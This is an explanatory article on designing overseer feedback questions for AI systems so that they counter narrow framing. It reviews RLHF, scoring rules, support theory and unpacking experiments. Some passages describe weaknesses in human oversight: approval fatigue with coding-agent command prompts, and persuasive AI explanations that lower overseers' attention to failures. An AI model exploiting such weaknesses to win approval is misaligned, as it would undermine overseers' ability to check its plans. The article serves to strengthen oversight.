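# Designing feedback elicitation that counteracts narrow framing in human overseers

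## What overseers are asked to judge, and what they leave out

AI developers rely on overseers, people who judge an AI system's output or plan for training, evaluation or approval. An overseer might be a contractor paid to compare chatbot answers, a doctor who rates medical replies, or a programmer who must approve a command before an AI system runs it. Feedback elicitation is how developers obtain these judgments. It covers the question they ask, the material they show and its order, and the form the answer must take. Overseers tend to judge what is in front of them and neglect other options, ways the output or plan could fail, and later consequences. A different question might correct this, but it might also change the answer without improving it, and much of the difficulty lies in telling which has happened.

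Suppose a software agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, proposes to migrate a company's customer database to a new server overnight. An overseer reads the plan and must say how likely the migration is to finish without data loss or an outage.

### Four forms of feedback

That overseer states a probability, but developers more often ask for a ranking, in which the overseer sees two plans and picks the better one. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) explains that comparisons are usually popular because designers assume people find comparing easier than scoring. The overseer might instead rate a single plan on a fixed scale, say from 1 to 10, or simply approve or reject it, as users of coding agents do many times a day.

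An overseer who gives a single score may miss subtle differences, because they have nothing to compare the output with. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that comparisons tend to amplify small and often unimportant differences in tone or style, although it tested AI models as judges, not people. A comparison does show the overseer an alternative, but if both migration plans lack a backup, the overseer can rank them well without ever thinking of backups. Probabilities are rarer in practice and more useful for research. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues asked people for the probability of each possible answer to a question before and after they discussed it with an AI model, so the researchers could measure how far each conversation had moved people towards or away from the truth.

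Many of these judgments are used to train models. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Next, they collect people's preferences between outputs and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which scores how good a piece of text is. Finally, the language model generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's InstructGPT established the recipe in 2022. RLHF is now one of several training stages, and developers also train models on tasks whose answers a program can check, but it remains the main way to teach a model things that people recognise more easily than they can define. Lambert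 calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective", and because it is learned from raters' preferences, it also picks up their oversights. If raters regularly overlook a missing backup, the reward model will learn not to penalise it, and training will favour plans that look good to someone who is not thinking about backups.

### Narrow framing

Narrow framing is the habit of judging an option on what is immediately presented, without the alternatives, consequences or related decisions that bear on it. The classic demonstration is in Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), which gave 150 people two decisions together and told them to look at both before answering. One was between a sure gain of $240 (A) and a 25% chance to gain $1,000 (B). The other was between a sure loss of $750 (C) and a 75% chance to lose $1,000 (D). Most people chose A,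 and most chose D. Each choice looks reasonable on its own, but the outcomes add up, so people were in effect choosing a combination. A with D gives a 25% chance of gaining $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. B with C is better by $10 whatever happens. A separate group of 86 people saw the combinations already added up.

| Combination | With 25% chance | With 75% chance | Share choosing it as two decisions | Share choosing it as one option |
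|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and D | win $240 | lose $760 | 73% | 0% |
| B and C | win $250 | lose $750 | 3% | 100% |

The result has held up, though at somewhat lower rates. In *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices* (2009), Rabin and Weizsäcker found that 28% of people in a laboratory chose the inferior pair for small amounts of real money, and about 60% did so for large imaginary amounts. When they offered the four combinations as a single choice, the figure fell to 0% in the laboratory and 6% in a survey of the American public. Spelling out the combinations helped less in another survey problem, where the share choosing an inferior combination fell only from 50% to 29%, and Rabin and Weizsäcker could not explain why. The share of people who frame narrowly is also less certain than the original numbers suggest. Rabin and Weizsäcker put it at about 89%, on the strong assumption that everyone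 has the same taste for risk. In *Revealing choice bracketing* (2024), Ellis and Freeman tested for narrow framing directly, in tasks about investing, sharing and shopping. The choices of 40–43% of their subjects were consistent with narrow framing, and those of 0–16% were consistent with taking all decisions together. After they adjusted for how precisely each account predicts behaviour, narrow framing best described 74% of subjects.

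People in these experiments had every number they needed on the page, but an overseer of an AI system usually does not, and can leave out at least three kinds of things when judging it.

The most obvious omission is alternatives to the proposed plan. When an agent proposes one plan for moving data to a new server overnight, the overseer may never ask whether it could move the data in batches or rehearse on a copy first. Asking whether the plan "will work" also doesn't bring to mind specific outcomes, such as the disk filling up or the new server rejecting half the records. A designer can name such possibilities in the question itself, which psychologists call unpacking.

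Overseers may leave out consequences that appear only after they give their judgment. Suppose the migration finishes cleanly at four in the morning, but at nine the billing system, which expects the old format, charges every customer twice. An overseer who considered only that night would have approved the migration. In some fields, nearly all the important effects come later. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* that the effects of a chatbot's reply to someone in distress unfold over months and years, long after a rater has scored it. Some researchers have tried to address this with hindsight simulation, in which the overseer sees a simulated outcome before giving a rating.

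Criteria are easier to miss, because an overseer can still give an answer without them. Two overseers who foresee exactly the same night may give different answers because they have settled differently, or not settled at all, whether twenty minutes of slow service counts as an outage or whether losing old log files counts as data loss. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the same point about "helpful", a standard criterion in RLHF. One annotator may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and another practical. A longer list of ways to fail won't resolve this kind of disagreement, so the designer has to say what counts as failure.

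### Scoring a judgment

In the migration example, someone can check by morning whether the plan worked, so it is possible to score the overseer. The crudest measure is accuracy, the share of yes-or-no judgments that turn out right. Calibration applies to probabilities. An overseer is well calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the plans they give a 90% chance of success do succeed. But calibration alone is not enough. If 80% of all migrations succeed, an overseer who answers "80%" every time without reading the plans is perfectly calibrated, but their answers don't help anyone tell good plans from bad ones.

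The Brier score, which takes its name from the meteorologist Glenn Brier, penalises both faults. For a single forecast it is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability of success and o is 1 if the plan succeeds and 0 if it fails. Lower is better. Suppose the overseer gives the migration a 90% chance. If it succeeds, the score is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. If it fails, the score is (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. A person who shrugs and says 50% scores 0.25 either way. One lucky night proves little, so researchers average the score over many forecasts. If the plans given a forecast of p really succeed with frequency c, the average works out as

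(p − c)² + c(1 − c).

The first term is the penalty for stating the wrong probability, and it is zero only when p equals c. The second term is the uncertainty that remains among those plans, which stating a different probability can't remove. An overseer therefore does best by reporting what they believe, which is why researchers like the measure.

It also shows why a change in people's answers is not evidence of an improvement. Suppose a designer adds a list of possible failures to the question, and overseers who used to say 90% now say 70%. If 70% of such plans succeed, the average Brier score improves from 0.25 to 0.21. If 90% succeed, the same change worsens it from 0.09 to 0.13. Readers can't tell which happened if the experimenter reports only the drop in forecasts. Ideally, the list would lower forecasts only for plans that go on to fail, since this would mean that overseers had learned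 to tell the plans apart and had not just become more pessimistic.

Wording alone can change people's answers substantially. In the same 1981 paper, Tversky and Kahneman described a disease that threatens 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 of them for certain and a gamble with the same expected number of survivors, and 72% chose the certain programme. Another group read that 400 people would die under the certain programme, which is the same outcome, and only 22% chose it. Both groups had the same facts, and the results don't show which group judged better.

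### Biases in favour of the answer on the screen

Narrow framing keeps people from thinking of relevant considerations. Two other biases affect how they treat the ones they do think of. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes and to discount the rest. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without paying enough attention to contrary evidence. Recchia and colleagues explain that overseers of AI are exposed to both because they may well start from the belief that a very capable system is usually right, and will often have seen its answer before they start checking. An overseer can then read a full list of the ways a migration might fail and conclude that the agent must have thought of them.

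*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a company post by Anthropic about its coding agent, reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests to run a particular command. In a test with 1,053 paid professional testers, the researchers replaced one such request with a plainly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more earlier requests. Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing manual approval with an automatic check, and the testers had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own projects. It is also unclear how much of the approval came from trust in the agent and how much from boredom. Still, the decline over a session is hard to explain except by repetition, and a longer approval prompt would have to overcome that effect too. The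 users who approve 97% of command requests reject 39% of whole plans. They may scrutinise plans more carefully, but they may also turn down a sound plan because they wanted something else.

### When there is no correct answer

Much of what developers ask overseers to judge, such as whether a reply is harmful or tactful, can't be checked against an outcome the way a database migration can be checked for lost data. Researchers can at least test whether each person's judgments are consistent.

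People often rate the same or equivalent items differently. Ghafouri and colleagues searched existing datasets for people who had rated the same thing more than once. One annotator had scored an identical exchange, a "Hello" and a routine offer of help, 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. They also examined *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI system from 0 to 100. Three pairs of requests differed only in wording, and 16.7% of the time the same person's ratings of the two versions were more than 30 points apart. Three pairs is a small sample, and a single researcher judged them equivalent, but the finding fits what Tversky and Kahneman saw with the disease problem.

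Li and colleagues' most striking claim is that filtering out the inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts, but about 11% seems a safer estimate. According to the paper's appendix, they drew five annotators at a time and took a majority vote. The verdict flipped for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when they used only the more consistent half of the annotators, and for 11 when they used only the less consistent half. Only adding the two counts gives the published figure. Even the 11% comes from a dataset in which they deliberately included many borderline requests, where a few points are enough to tip a vote, and any random half of the annotators would presumably flip some of them.

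The measure of inconsistency is also flawed. It counts annotators as inconsistent if their ratings vary about as much within a theme, such as self-harm, as across randomly chosen requests. But a theme contains both mild and grave requests, so the ratings of an annotator who carefully tells them apart will also vary a good deal. The repeated ratings are stronger evidence, and they are inconsistent enough to be a concern on their own.

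Ghafouri and colleagues sort unstable answers by cause, and the causes call for different treatment. Of 44 cases in which someone's scores for identical content differed by 15 points or more, they attributed 25 to people who had no opinion and answered because the form required it. A better question probably wouldn't help there, because there is no opinion to elicit. In another 14 cases, people seemed to form a judgment on the spot from whatever struck them at the time. The question partly determines these answers, so a designer who lists consequences will influence them, for better or worse. In both kinds of case, anyone testing a new question needs to know how much the answers would vary if the question stayed the same.

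But disagreement between people can be quite stable. Jafari and colleagues had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI replies to invented mental health messages on eight criteria, after a 90-minute session to align their use of the scales. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between the replies. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and researchers conventionally call anything under 0.40 poor. Agreement was lowest on whether a reply made clear the limits of what an AI can offer. One psychiatrist gave 92% of replies a 2 out of 5 on this criterion, and explained in an interview that a high mark required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI. Another was satisfied if the reply did not pretend to be therapy and suggested professional help. Neither had obviously overlooked anything. Three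 raters are too few to establish how common such differences are, but the study shows that they can persist despite expertise, a detailed rubric and a calibration session.

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that what counts as a better judgment in cases like these depends on why the developers are asking. They may want annotators to apply the developers' own judgment to cases the developers have no time to look at. The standard is then what the developers would have said, and they may overrule any annotator who departs from it. InstructGPT's developers worked largely in this way, and screened prospective annotators partly by how often they agreed with the researchers. Alternatively, developers may treat annotations as evidence, either of some fact or of what a community believes. Or they may give annotators some authority as a representative sample of the public,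 which Coyne compares to a "mini-legislature". The group's decision then counts because of who its members are, not because it is correct.

Whether a prompt improves feedback can depend on which of these models of the annotator's role applies. Suppose the developers write a list of consequences for annotators to consider before they rate a reply. If annotators are there to extend the developers' judgment, the list is good instruction. If they supply evidence about facts, the list is good to the extent that it makes them more accurate, which someone has to test. If they supply evidence about what the public thinks, the list may make them less representative, since the public has not read it. And if they have authority over the developers, the developers are using the list to influence the people who are supposed to govern them. Perhaps a list from a neutral party would be acceptable, much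 as a court may instruct a jury, but the case for it would then rest on fairness, which accuracy measures such as the Brier score don't capture. Using AI raters does not remove the problem, because somebody still has to choose the principles they apply.

Coyne recommends that developers split annotation into separate dimensions and choose a model for each. The migration plan can be split into three questions. How likely it is to lose data is a question of fact, so the overseer's answer is evidence that can be checked against the result the next morning. The company decides whether twenty minutes of slow service counts as an outage, so the overseer should answer as the company would. Whether customers should bear a one-in-twenty risk to their records for the sake of a cheaper server is a value judgment, which an overseer can't make by giving a probability.

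## Support theory: why describing possibilities in detail changes their judged probability

When an overseer gives the database migration a 90% chance of success, they have weighed success against failure, so their answer depends partly on what "failure" brings to mind. The main psychological theory of such judgments, from Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994), implies that people who read a list of ways the migration could fail will usually think failure more likely than people who read only that it might fail. Rival theories make different predictions for some of the lists a designer might well write.

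### Probability and description

In probability theory, the probability of an event does not depend on how it is described. "Homicide" and "homicide by an acquaintance or a stranger" cover the same deaths, so they must be equally probable. But when Rottenstreich and Tversky tried both wordings in 1997, people gave the longer one a higher probability. Psychologists had known of similar results since the 1970s, and Tversky and Koehler explained them by proposing that people judge the probability of descriptions of events, which they called hypotheses, rather than of the events themselves.

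Each hypothesis has some degree of support, meaning the strength of the evidence a person perceives for it as it is described. Support can come from data, such as how many past migrations failed, or from an impression, such as how closely this plan resembles a careful one. The focal hypothesis is the one whose probability the question asks for. If A is the focal hypothesis and B is the alternative, the judged probability of A is its share of the total support:

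P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

An overseer who finds 6 units of support for success and 3 for failure will therefore put success at 6/9, or 67%. The units are arbitrary because only the ratio matters.

The theory's other assumption concerns unpacking. Let F stand for "the migration fails", and let F₁ and F₂ be two kinds of failure that don't overlap and together cover every case. Then

s(F) ≤ s(F₁ or F₂) ≤ s(F₁) + s(F₂)

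A description that names the kinds of failure has at least as much support as the general one, but no more than the total people would reach by judging each kind separately. Tversky and Koehler originally treated the support for the named list as equal to that total. Rottenstreich and Tversky's 1997 revision allowed it to be lower, since people may lump the items back together after reading them. A designer who asks one question about "data loss or an outage" should therefore expect a lower figure than the total from two separate questions.

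Rottenstreich and Tversky also asked one group how likely it was that a criminal trial would not end in a guilty verdict. Another group judged the chance of "either a not guilty verdict or a hung jury", and its median answer was higher. Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai, in *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, describe the theory's two explanations for such results. The first is reminding, since people may not have thought of hung juries until the question mentioned them. The second is salience, since people may give more weight to a possibility they already knew about once someone mentions it. Listing possibilities should have little effect on an engineer who has run fifty migrations if it works only by reminding, but it could change that engineer's answer if it works by salience.

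### The discount on everything else

Developers often ask overseers about one possibility, such as success, and leave the others unnamed. Psychologists call that remainder the residual hypothesis. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, measured how much support it loses by going unnamed. If the other possibilities are B, C and D, then

s(not A) = w × (s(B) + s(C) + s(D))

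where w lies between 0 and 1. When w is 1, the unnamed possibilities count in full. When it is 0.5, half of their support goes missing.

Suppose the migration must end in exactly one of four ways: it succeeds, loses data, causes an outage, or overruns into the working day. An overseer finds support of 6 for success and 2 for each kind of failure. If the question mentions only success, and w is 0.5, the overseer will judge the chance of success to be

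6 / (6 + 0.5 × 6) = 6/9 = 0.67

If the question names all three failures and the overseer gives each its full weight, the answer becomes

6 / (6 + 2 + 2 + 2) = 6/12 = 0.50

The plan is the same in both cases, and the theory offers no way to tell which figure is more accurate. Whether unpacking helps depends on people's initial estimates, as Peetz, Buehler and colleagues found in *Bigger Not Better* when they asked people to predict their own spending. Unpacking the expenses raised the predictions in all four studies, but that could improve accuracy only where people had been predicting too little.

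Koehler and colleagues had no real outcomes to compare with people's answers, so they checked whether the answers were consistent. If exactly one of several possibilities is true, their probabilities must add up to 100%. In the migration example, an overseer who judges each failure on its own, with w still at 0.5, gives it a probability of 2 / (2 + 0.5 × 10), or 2/7. The four answers then add up to 6/9 + 3 × 2/7, or about 152%. This is called subadditivity, which means that the judged probability of the whole is less than the sum of the judged probabilities of its parts.

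In their main experiment, 115 Stanford students and staff read about college students who each had one of four majors: economics, political science, psychology or sociology. Participants judged the probability of each major knowing only one course the student had taken. They did this for four courses, in a mixed order and with a different student's name each time, so that they would not just make their answers add up to 100%. A separate group of 46 students rated how closely each course was related to each major on a scale from 0 to 10, and these ratings served as the measure of support.

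| Course taken | Average relatedness to the four majors | Total judged probability of the four majors |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 7.3 | 218% |
| Western Civilization | 6.5 | 196% |
| French Literature | 2.8 | 161% |
| Modern Physics | 2.0 | 142% |

Only 7 of the 115 participants gave probabilities totaling 100% or less, although the instructions had pointed out that giving one major 35% leaves 65% for the others. For the statistics course, the four probabilities averaged about 55% when they must average 25%, so the answers were too high overall. But we can't tell from the total which answers were too high, and a prompt that brought the total down to 100% could still leave them all wrong.

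### Strong cases and neglected rivals

Evidence that fits all the possibilities also raises the total, because people judge each possibility to be more probable. Koehler and colleagues call this the enhancement effect. For example, a statistics course suits every social science, so it should not make all four majors more probable at once, but people judged as if it did.

A fixed w can't explain it. If every support doubles and w stays the same, the ratios stay the same too, and so do the judged probabilities. Koehler and colleagues therefore let the discount depend on the focal hypothesis:

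w = 1 − b × s(A)

where b is a positive number estimated from the data. The stronger the case for A, the smaller the share of support its rivals keep. With b at 0.107, this model's predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with people's average answers, compared with 0.62 for a fixed w.

The direction of the effect is better supported than its linear form. At that value of b, the rivals' weight would reach zero when relatedness is about 9.3 out of 10, but people don't seem to disregard rivals completely. For an economics major who had taken statistics, the strongest pairing in the experiment, the formula gives about 87%, while participants answered 66% on average. In another experiment, about suspects in two crime stories, the linear model tracked people's answers more closely than a fixed w did, but its average error was no smaller.

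Koehler and colleagues speculate that people merge the unnamed possibilities into a composite before they look at the evidence. The composite keeps only what its members have in common. For example, evidence that a burglar carried off heavy goods should help to clear a suspect with a bad back, but it doesn't count against "somebody else did it". Similarly, a report that the new server's disk is nearly full is strong evidence that the migration will overrun or lose data, but an overseer who has only a vague idea of "failure" may not see the connection.

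Whether people consider alternatives one by one can depend on the strength of the candidate they are judging. In *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, Brenner and Koehler (1999) give the example of a popular incumbent in an election. Someone judging the incumbent's chances may think of reasons the incumbent might lose, such as rumours about shady business dealings, without considering why each challenger might win. They would more naturally think of the stronger rivals one by one if asked about a weak candidate. Brenner and Koehler also replaced the single w with a separate weight for each unnamed possibility, and found that the weights varied. A checklist should therefore have the most effect when it names failures that overseers had been discounting heavily.

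All this suggests a danger in persuasive AI answers, although it is an inference, because the people in these experiments were judging students and suspects and not the work of an AI. Suppose the agent explains its migration plan so well that support for success rises from 6 to 9, while each failure still has support of 2. Set b at 1/12, which gives the earlier w of 0.5 when support for success is 6. Now w falls to 0.25, and judged success rises to

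9 / (9 + 0.25 × 6) = 9/10.5 = 0.86

If w had stayed at 0.5, the answer would have been 75%. The explanation therefore raises the overseer's estimate by about 8 points because it is a good argument for success, and by another 11 because the overseer thinks less about failure. The 8 points may be justified if the agent's argument is sound, but the other 11 are not based on any evidence about the failures. A list that restored the failures to full weight would lower the estimate to 9/15, or 60%. That is a drop of 26 points, compared with 17 for the less persuasive explanation, so under this model lists should matter most when the agent's argument is most persuasive.

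A real list would probably achieve less. In another experiment, Koehler and colleagues asked 151 people for the probability that a student majored in, say, economics "rather than another social science", and asked 31 others the same question with the three rival majors named. The totals averaged about 163% in the first group and 143% in the second, so naming the alternatives removed only about a third of the excess over 100%. The second group was small, but the result fits the revised theory, in which a list can have less support than its parts combined.

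The same experiment shows how extra information can inflate confidence. Participants first read one or two facts about a student called Greg, then learned that he had taken a class on comparative government, worked with disabled children, worked at an investment bank and cared about class differences. These additions pointed to different majors without favouring any. Yet when the rival majors were not spelled out, the total of the probabilities judged for Greg's possible majors rose from 148% to 188%. An agent's long account of a company's database might have a similar effect if its details fit failure as well as success.

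Asking about frequencies seems to help. When Koehler and colleagues asked what proportion of social science students in a course had a given major, rather than how likely one named student was to have it, the totals fell from 187% to 161% for statistics and from 157% to 111% for French literature. An overseer could estimate how many out of a hundred similar migrations would succeed, though it may be hard to say which migrations count as similar.

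### When a list pushes the other way

In support theory, naming examples of a category can raise its judged probability or leave it unchanged, but never lower it. Yet students in a 1999 experiment judged death from "a natural cause" more likely than death from "asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause". *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings* (Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski, 2001) recounts this result and also notes that Rottenstreich and Tversky had predicted the opposite effect three times and found it only twice.

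Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, explained such reversals with what psychologists now call the narrow interpretation conjecture. People who read "a natural cause" think of typical ones, such as heart disease. People who read a list think mainly of the items on it, even if it ends with "or some other natural cause". The listed examples can therefore replace the ones people would have thought of themselves, whereas support theory assumes the two add together.

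The effect of a list then depends on which examples it names. Typical examples should change little, because people would have thought of them anyway. Atypical examples should raise the judged probability of the category if the evidence for them is strong and lower it if the evidence is weak. Sloman and colleagues found no change with typical examples and lower judged probabilities with atypical ones.

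Suppose a designer adds a list to the migration question, but names only remote failures, such as a fire at the data centre or a fault in the processor, followed by "or it fails in some other way". Their total support is 2. If they replace the overseer's own vague idea of failure, which had support of 3, judged success becomes

6 / (6 + 2) = 6/8 = 0.75

Under support theory, the same list could not raise the answer above 67%. If the narrow interpretation conjecture is right, the list makes the overseer more confident, even though the designer meant it to make them more careful.

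Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski also tested whether having the examples in mind was enough to change people's judgments. Some participants studied a word list for a memory test and then judged the general category, while others saw the same words in the question. Atypical examples lowered the judgments only when they were part of the question. If overseers respond the same way, it would matter whether a designer puts failure modes in the question or in training material that people read beforehand. However, the experiment used everyday subjects, such as which pets a child might hate, and asked for judgments within minutes of the memory task.

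Support theory could accommodate these results with fairly small changes. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski suggest letting listed examples replace others, allowing some examples to count against a category, or averaging the examples' support instead of adding it. Averaging would explain why people who read about Linda, an outspoken, socially conscious woman, found more support for "journalist" than for "journalist or realtor", even though the second can't be less probable. Hadjichristidis and colleagues suggest that people average when they judge by resemblance and add when they judge by frequency. If so, an overseer who asks whether a plan looks like the kind that fails may be easier to mislead with weak examples than one who tries to count failures.

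Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai also found, in four experiments with 1,115 people, that people gave higher probabilities when the examples were diverse. For instance, they judged an Italian businessman more likely to visit "Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki or some other European city" than "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city". There is little evidence that diverse examples have this effect by reminding people of more of the category. People who had seen diverse examples could list about as many further ones as people who had seen similar examples. Their lists covered slightly more subcategories, but this did not account for the difference in their probability judgments.

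The result of their lottery experiment is even harder to explain as an effect of reminding people of possibilities. All participants read that a person held every ticket above 50 in a lottery of 100. They rated a win with "57, 74, 89 or any other of their tickets" as more probable than a win with "70, 72, 74 or any other", by 3.98 to 3.68 on a six-point scale. People who know that the person holds every ticket above 50 should not need reminding that this includes number 60.

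Some people may also take the examples as a hint about what the question means. Hadjichristidis and colleagues found that the choice of examples affected what people counted as a member for three of their twelve categories, including "a present for a mother", though this did not explain the whole effect. An overseer who reads three kinds of disk failure may conclude that the designer is asking only about hardware. A low answer would then be reasonable for that narrower question, and the remedy would be to define failure more clearly.

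Detail can also make an event seem less likely. *Unpacking Unpacking* (Redden and Frederick, 2011) often found this effect across six studies, particularly when people already had the details in mind. Redden and Frederick argue that longer descriptions are harder to process, and that people take this difficulty as a sign that the event is improbable. An experienced engineer who reads a list of familiar failures might therefore judge failure less likely. Attaching a small probability to each item could lower the estimate further, although *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves, 2024) traces much of the earlier evidence for this to a few people who gave extremely low answers.

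### Asking about success or asking about failure

Support theory treats the two sides of a question alike. If one group judges the probability of success rather than failure and another judges failure rather than success, their average answers should add up to 100%, because each answer is a share of the same total support. Brenner and Koehler note that the answers usually do when each side is a single, specific possibility. They therefore attribute totals above 100% to lumping alternatives together, rather than to a general bias towards whatever the question asks about.

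But Macchi, Osherson and Krantz reported in 1999 that people's probabilities for two opposite possibilities can add up to less than 100%, which psychologists call superadditivity. Later experiments found totals both above and below 100%. These results led to a revised equation that can give the focal hypothesis and its alternative different weights. The revised equation predicted people's answers more accurately than the original.

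We can model unequal weights by multiplying the alternative's support by a number k. Suppose an overseer has read the full list of failures and finds support of 6 for both success and failure. If k is 1.25, they will put the probability of success at 6 / (6 + 7.5), or 44%. If asked about failure instead, they will also say 44%, which implies a 56% chance of success. If k is 0.8, both answers are 56%. A designer who asks only for the probability of failure therefore can't safely subtract it from 100% to find the probability the overseer would give for success.

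Unequal weights also complicate the measurement of w. An experimenter who sees only a probability can't distinguish an overseer who neglects the unnamed failures from one who gives less weight to anything the question isn't about. A list of failures might help only the first. To tell them apart, the experimenter can name the failures in full, then ask some overseers for the probability of success and others for the probability of failure. If the two averages still don't add up to 100%, neglect of unnamed failures can't be the reason.

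### What the accounts predict for a checklist

Suppose a designer adds a checklist of failure modes to the migration question, ending with "or it fails in some other way". The main accounts imply different changes in the judged probability of success, depending on what is on the list.

| Failures on the list | Support theory | Narrow interpretation | Difficulty of processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious ones the overseer had overlooked | Falls | Falls | Uncertain, because the reminder and the added difficulty pull in opposite directions |
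| Typical ones the overseer already had in mind | Falls through salience, or stays the same | Stays the same | Rises |
| Remote ones with little evidence behind them | Falls slightly, or stays the same | Rises | Probably rises |

An experiment that lists only serious, overlooked failures can't distinguish support theory from narrow interpretation, because both predict that confidence in the plan will fall. Listing remote failures is a much better test. If that raises confidence, support theory in its original form is wrong about checklists, though a version that allowed replacement could still be right. Listing typical failures is less informative, since both theories are compatible with confidence staying the same.

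Experimenters also have to rule out the simpler explanation that people tend to spread probability evenly over the options they see. In that case, listing three failures beside one success could lower an overseer's estimate of success even if the overseer never thought about the failures.

The difference between the accounts matters most for a checklist that a company writes once and attaches to every plan. Many of its items will be unlikely for any given plan, and it may omit the failure most likely to ruin this migration, such as the billing system's dependence on the old format. Support theory implies that if overseers are already too confident, such a list is at worst useless. If the narrow interpretation conjecture is right, the list could make them even more confident.

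## Experiments that unpack possibilities in probability judgments

Experiments since the 1970s suggest that people allow for only part of what a list omits, so overseers may not fully allow for problems in a billing system that their checklist leaves out. The experiments also suggest that the way a designer divides up the possibilities can change people's answers even when nothing is missing. Few of these experiments had a correct answer to score against, so most show that a list changes people's judgments but not whether it improves them.

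### Missing branches

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches, and engineers use it to judge how safe the system is. In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted as a book chapter in 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a tree of reasons why a car might not start and asked how many of 100 such cases belonged to each main branch. Other people saw the same tree with three main branches missing. If they had allowed for the gap, their count for "other problems" would have risen by the number of cases the first group assigned to those three branches. Among experienced garage mechanics, it rose only half that much.

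Suppose mechanics who see the whole tree put 10 cases under "other problems" and 40 under the three branches that are later removed. Mechanics who see the shorter tree should then put 50 cases under "other problems". If the category grows by only half as much as it should, they will put 30 there and spread the other 20 across the branches they still see. They then judge all the causes on those branches to be more common, without any new evidence about cars.

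College students were also insensitive to the omissions. Both comparisons used the judgments people made when they saw the full tree, not a garage's repair records. The experiments therefore show that people fail to allow for missing branches, but not how accurately they judged the real causes of breakdowns. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that adding detail to the branches made little difference, but that people judged a branch more important when it was presented as two. This suggests that the number of items on the page may explain many unpacking effects more simply.

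Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people neglect missing branches. People may not think of causes whose branch is missing, which psychologists call an availability effect. They may be unsure where a cause belongs, and file a flat battery under "starting system" because that is the closest remaining heading. Or they may assume that whoever drew the tree would have included anything important. To distinguish these explanations, Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the story behind the tree was, and separately recorded which causes people came up with.

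The right remedy depends on which explanation applies. An overseer who hasn't thought of the billing system needs a reminder. An overseer who trusts the checklist needs to know that its author wrote it for migrations in general and never looked at this one. If the trouble is that a rejected record could count as either data loss or a billing fault, the headings need to be clearer.

In an experiment in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about a fault tree's subject were more accurate and less biased than those who knew less, but they still did not allow fully for the missing branches. This fits the idea that people overlook causes they can't easily recall, though knowing more may also help people tell which heading a fault belongs under.

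### Causes of death and uncertain diagnoses

In support theory's best-known demonstration, reported in *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler found that people gave a higher chance of death from heart disease, cancer or other natural causes than of death from a natural cause. These judgments can be checked because governments count deaths by cause, and natural causes account for roughly nine in ten deaths in the United States. Whether unpacking improves accuracy here depends on which side the experimenter unpacks. A list of diseases will improve the answer of someone who had put natural deaths at 60%. But the same person presumably puts unnatural deaths at about 40%, and a list of accidents and murders would push that figure further from the truth.

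Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, gave 59 junior doctors at Stanford the case of a 22-year-old actress with twelve hours of pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half of them judged the probabilities of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half judged the same two diagnoses, three more (appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease), and "none of the above". The researchers told the doctors that the patient had only one condition, so the probabilities should add up to 100%.

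Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" an average probability of 50%, while doctors with the long list, which named some of those other possibilities, gave the same set a total of 69%. Most of the extra 19 points came from gastroenteritis, which fell from 31% to 16%. By subtraction, ectopic pregnancy lost only about 4 points. Naming more diseases therefore changed how likely doctors thought the two original diagnoses were relative to each other, although the longer list contained no evidence about either. Since the actress had no known final diagnosis, we can't say which list produced the better judgments. Doctors with the short list may well have failed to think of appendicitis, though they probably knew about it.

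Their next result is harder to explain by reminding. Redelmeier and colleagues described a 67-year-old retired farmer with a heart attack to 52 experienced physicians in Tel Aviv and asked each physician about only one of four outcomes.

| Outcome | Average judged probability |
|---|---|
| Dies during this hospital stay | 14% |
| Survives the stay but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives more than one year but less than ten | 55% |
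| Survives more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

The four outcomes cover every possible length of life, and doctors already know that a patient might live for five years. Redelmeier and colleagues therefore attribute the excess to attention, with doctors giving too much weight to the period they were asked about. All four averages were also higher than the frequencies that medical journals report for such patients. With about 13 doctors per outcome, the individual averages are rough, but the confidence interval for the total starts at 134%, well above 100%.

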